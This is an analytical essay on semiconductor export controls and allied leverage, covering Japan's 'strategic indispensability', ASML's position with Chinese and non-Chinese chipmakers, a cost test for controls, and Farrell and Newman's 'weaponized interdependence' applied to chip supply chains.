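In December 2020 a policy group in Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to pursue "strategic autonomy", meaning less dependence on other countries, and "strategic indispensability", meaning influence gained by making products that other countries cannot do without. Japan had become indispensable in several chip materials and machines long before 2023. Such positions are more common than the term suggests. Real Instituto Elcano counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region holds over 65 percent of the world market.

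Both sides of the argument over alignment can appeal to this idea. CSIS uses it to argue for selling more to China, saying that a supplier that stops selling loses its leverage and gives its customers a reason to replace it. Supporters of controls reply that a supplier also becomes dispensable if its customers learn to copy its machines. CNAS argues that Chinese engineers already learn from the sale and servicing of foreign equipment, and that continued trade therefore also speeds up replacement.

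The two arguments concern different customers. If ASML stops selling immersion machines in China, it becomes less important to Chinese chipmakers, but TSMC and Samsung need its EUV machines as much as before. Its standing with them depends on its technical lead. Controls on China threaten that lead only if they reduce the money or knowledge ASML puts into its next machines, or help a Chinese rival catch up and sell abroad.

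A toolmaker's ability to fund development depends on how many machines it sells. Suppose it spends €2 billion developing a machine and expects to sell 100, so each sale has to recover €20 million. If a control blocks 20 of those sales, each of the remaining 80 has to recover €25 million. The firm must then charge more, accept a lower profit or spend less on the next model. It would lose fewer sales during a shortage, when other customers could buy some of the machines.

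Toolmakers also learn from their customers. A machine that runs day and night in a factory reveals faults that the manufacturer's tests missed, and engineers use these findings to improve the next model. Toolmakers can learn from Chinese fabs in some fields, because these fabs push immersion machines unusually hard by exposing the same layer several times and buy many tools for older chips. ASML, however, learns about EUV from TSMC, Samsung and other chipmakers outside China. Japanese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning machines are therefore likely to lose more knowledge than ASML, and they also face stronger Chinese competitors.

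Over the long term, a rough test is whether controls delay a Chinese competitor for long enough to pay for the lost sales:

years of delay × sales protected each year > years of control × sales lost each year

Suppose a control costs a toolmaker €3 billion in sales a year for ten years, or €30 billion in all. If a Chinese rival would otherwise take €10 billion a year of its business outside China, the control must delay that rival by more than three years to pay for itself. The required delay is longer if the firm values early sales more than later ones. If the control instead speeds up the rival's progress, the firm loses sales to both the control and the rival. Researchers have not yet settled which effect is stronger for any major type of machine, so partner firms cannot be sure that they will gain more than they lose.

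Closer integration with the United States also increases American leverage over partners. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to run through a few central points, and that a government with legal authority over such a point can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main examples are the internet and the SWIFT system for messages between banks.

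Chip supply chains offer both kinds of power. American design software, light sources and chipmaking tools let Washington block sales by companies in other countries, and the MATCH Act would use that chokepoint against partners that failed to align. Some Pax Silica projects could also expand Washington's ability to monitor trade. The proposed Silicon Highway would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to decide which shipments get faster treatment. According to Bureaucracy Times, it is still unclear who could see the data or how companies could correct errors. A Japanese supplier might get faster deliveries through Panama but give officials a detailed record of its customers.

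The dependence is mutual, since no American chipmaker can make leading chips without ASML's machines. But the Netherlands would find its leverage much harder to use than the United States would, because withholding EUV machines from American companies would harm ASML's best customers and damage relations with the Netherlands' most important military ally. The leverage is more useful for getting Washington to negotiate than as a threat the Netherlands would want to carry out, and the Netherlands had it before aligning with US export controls.
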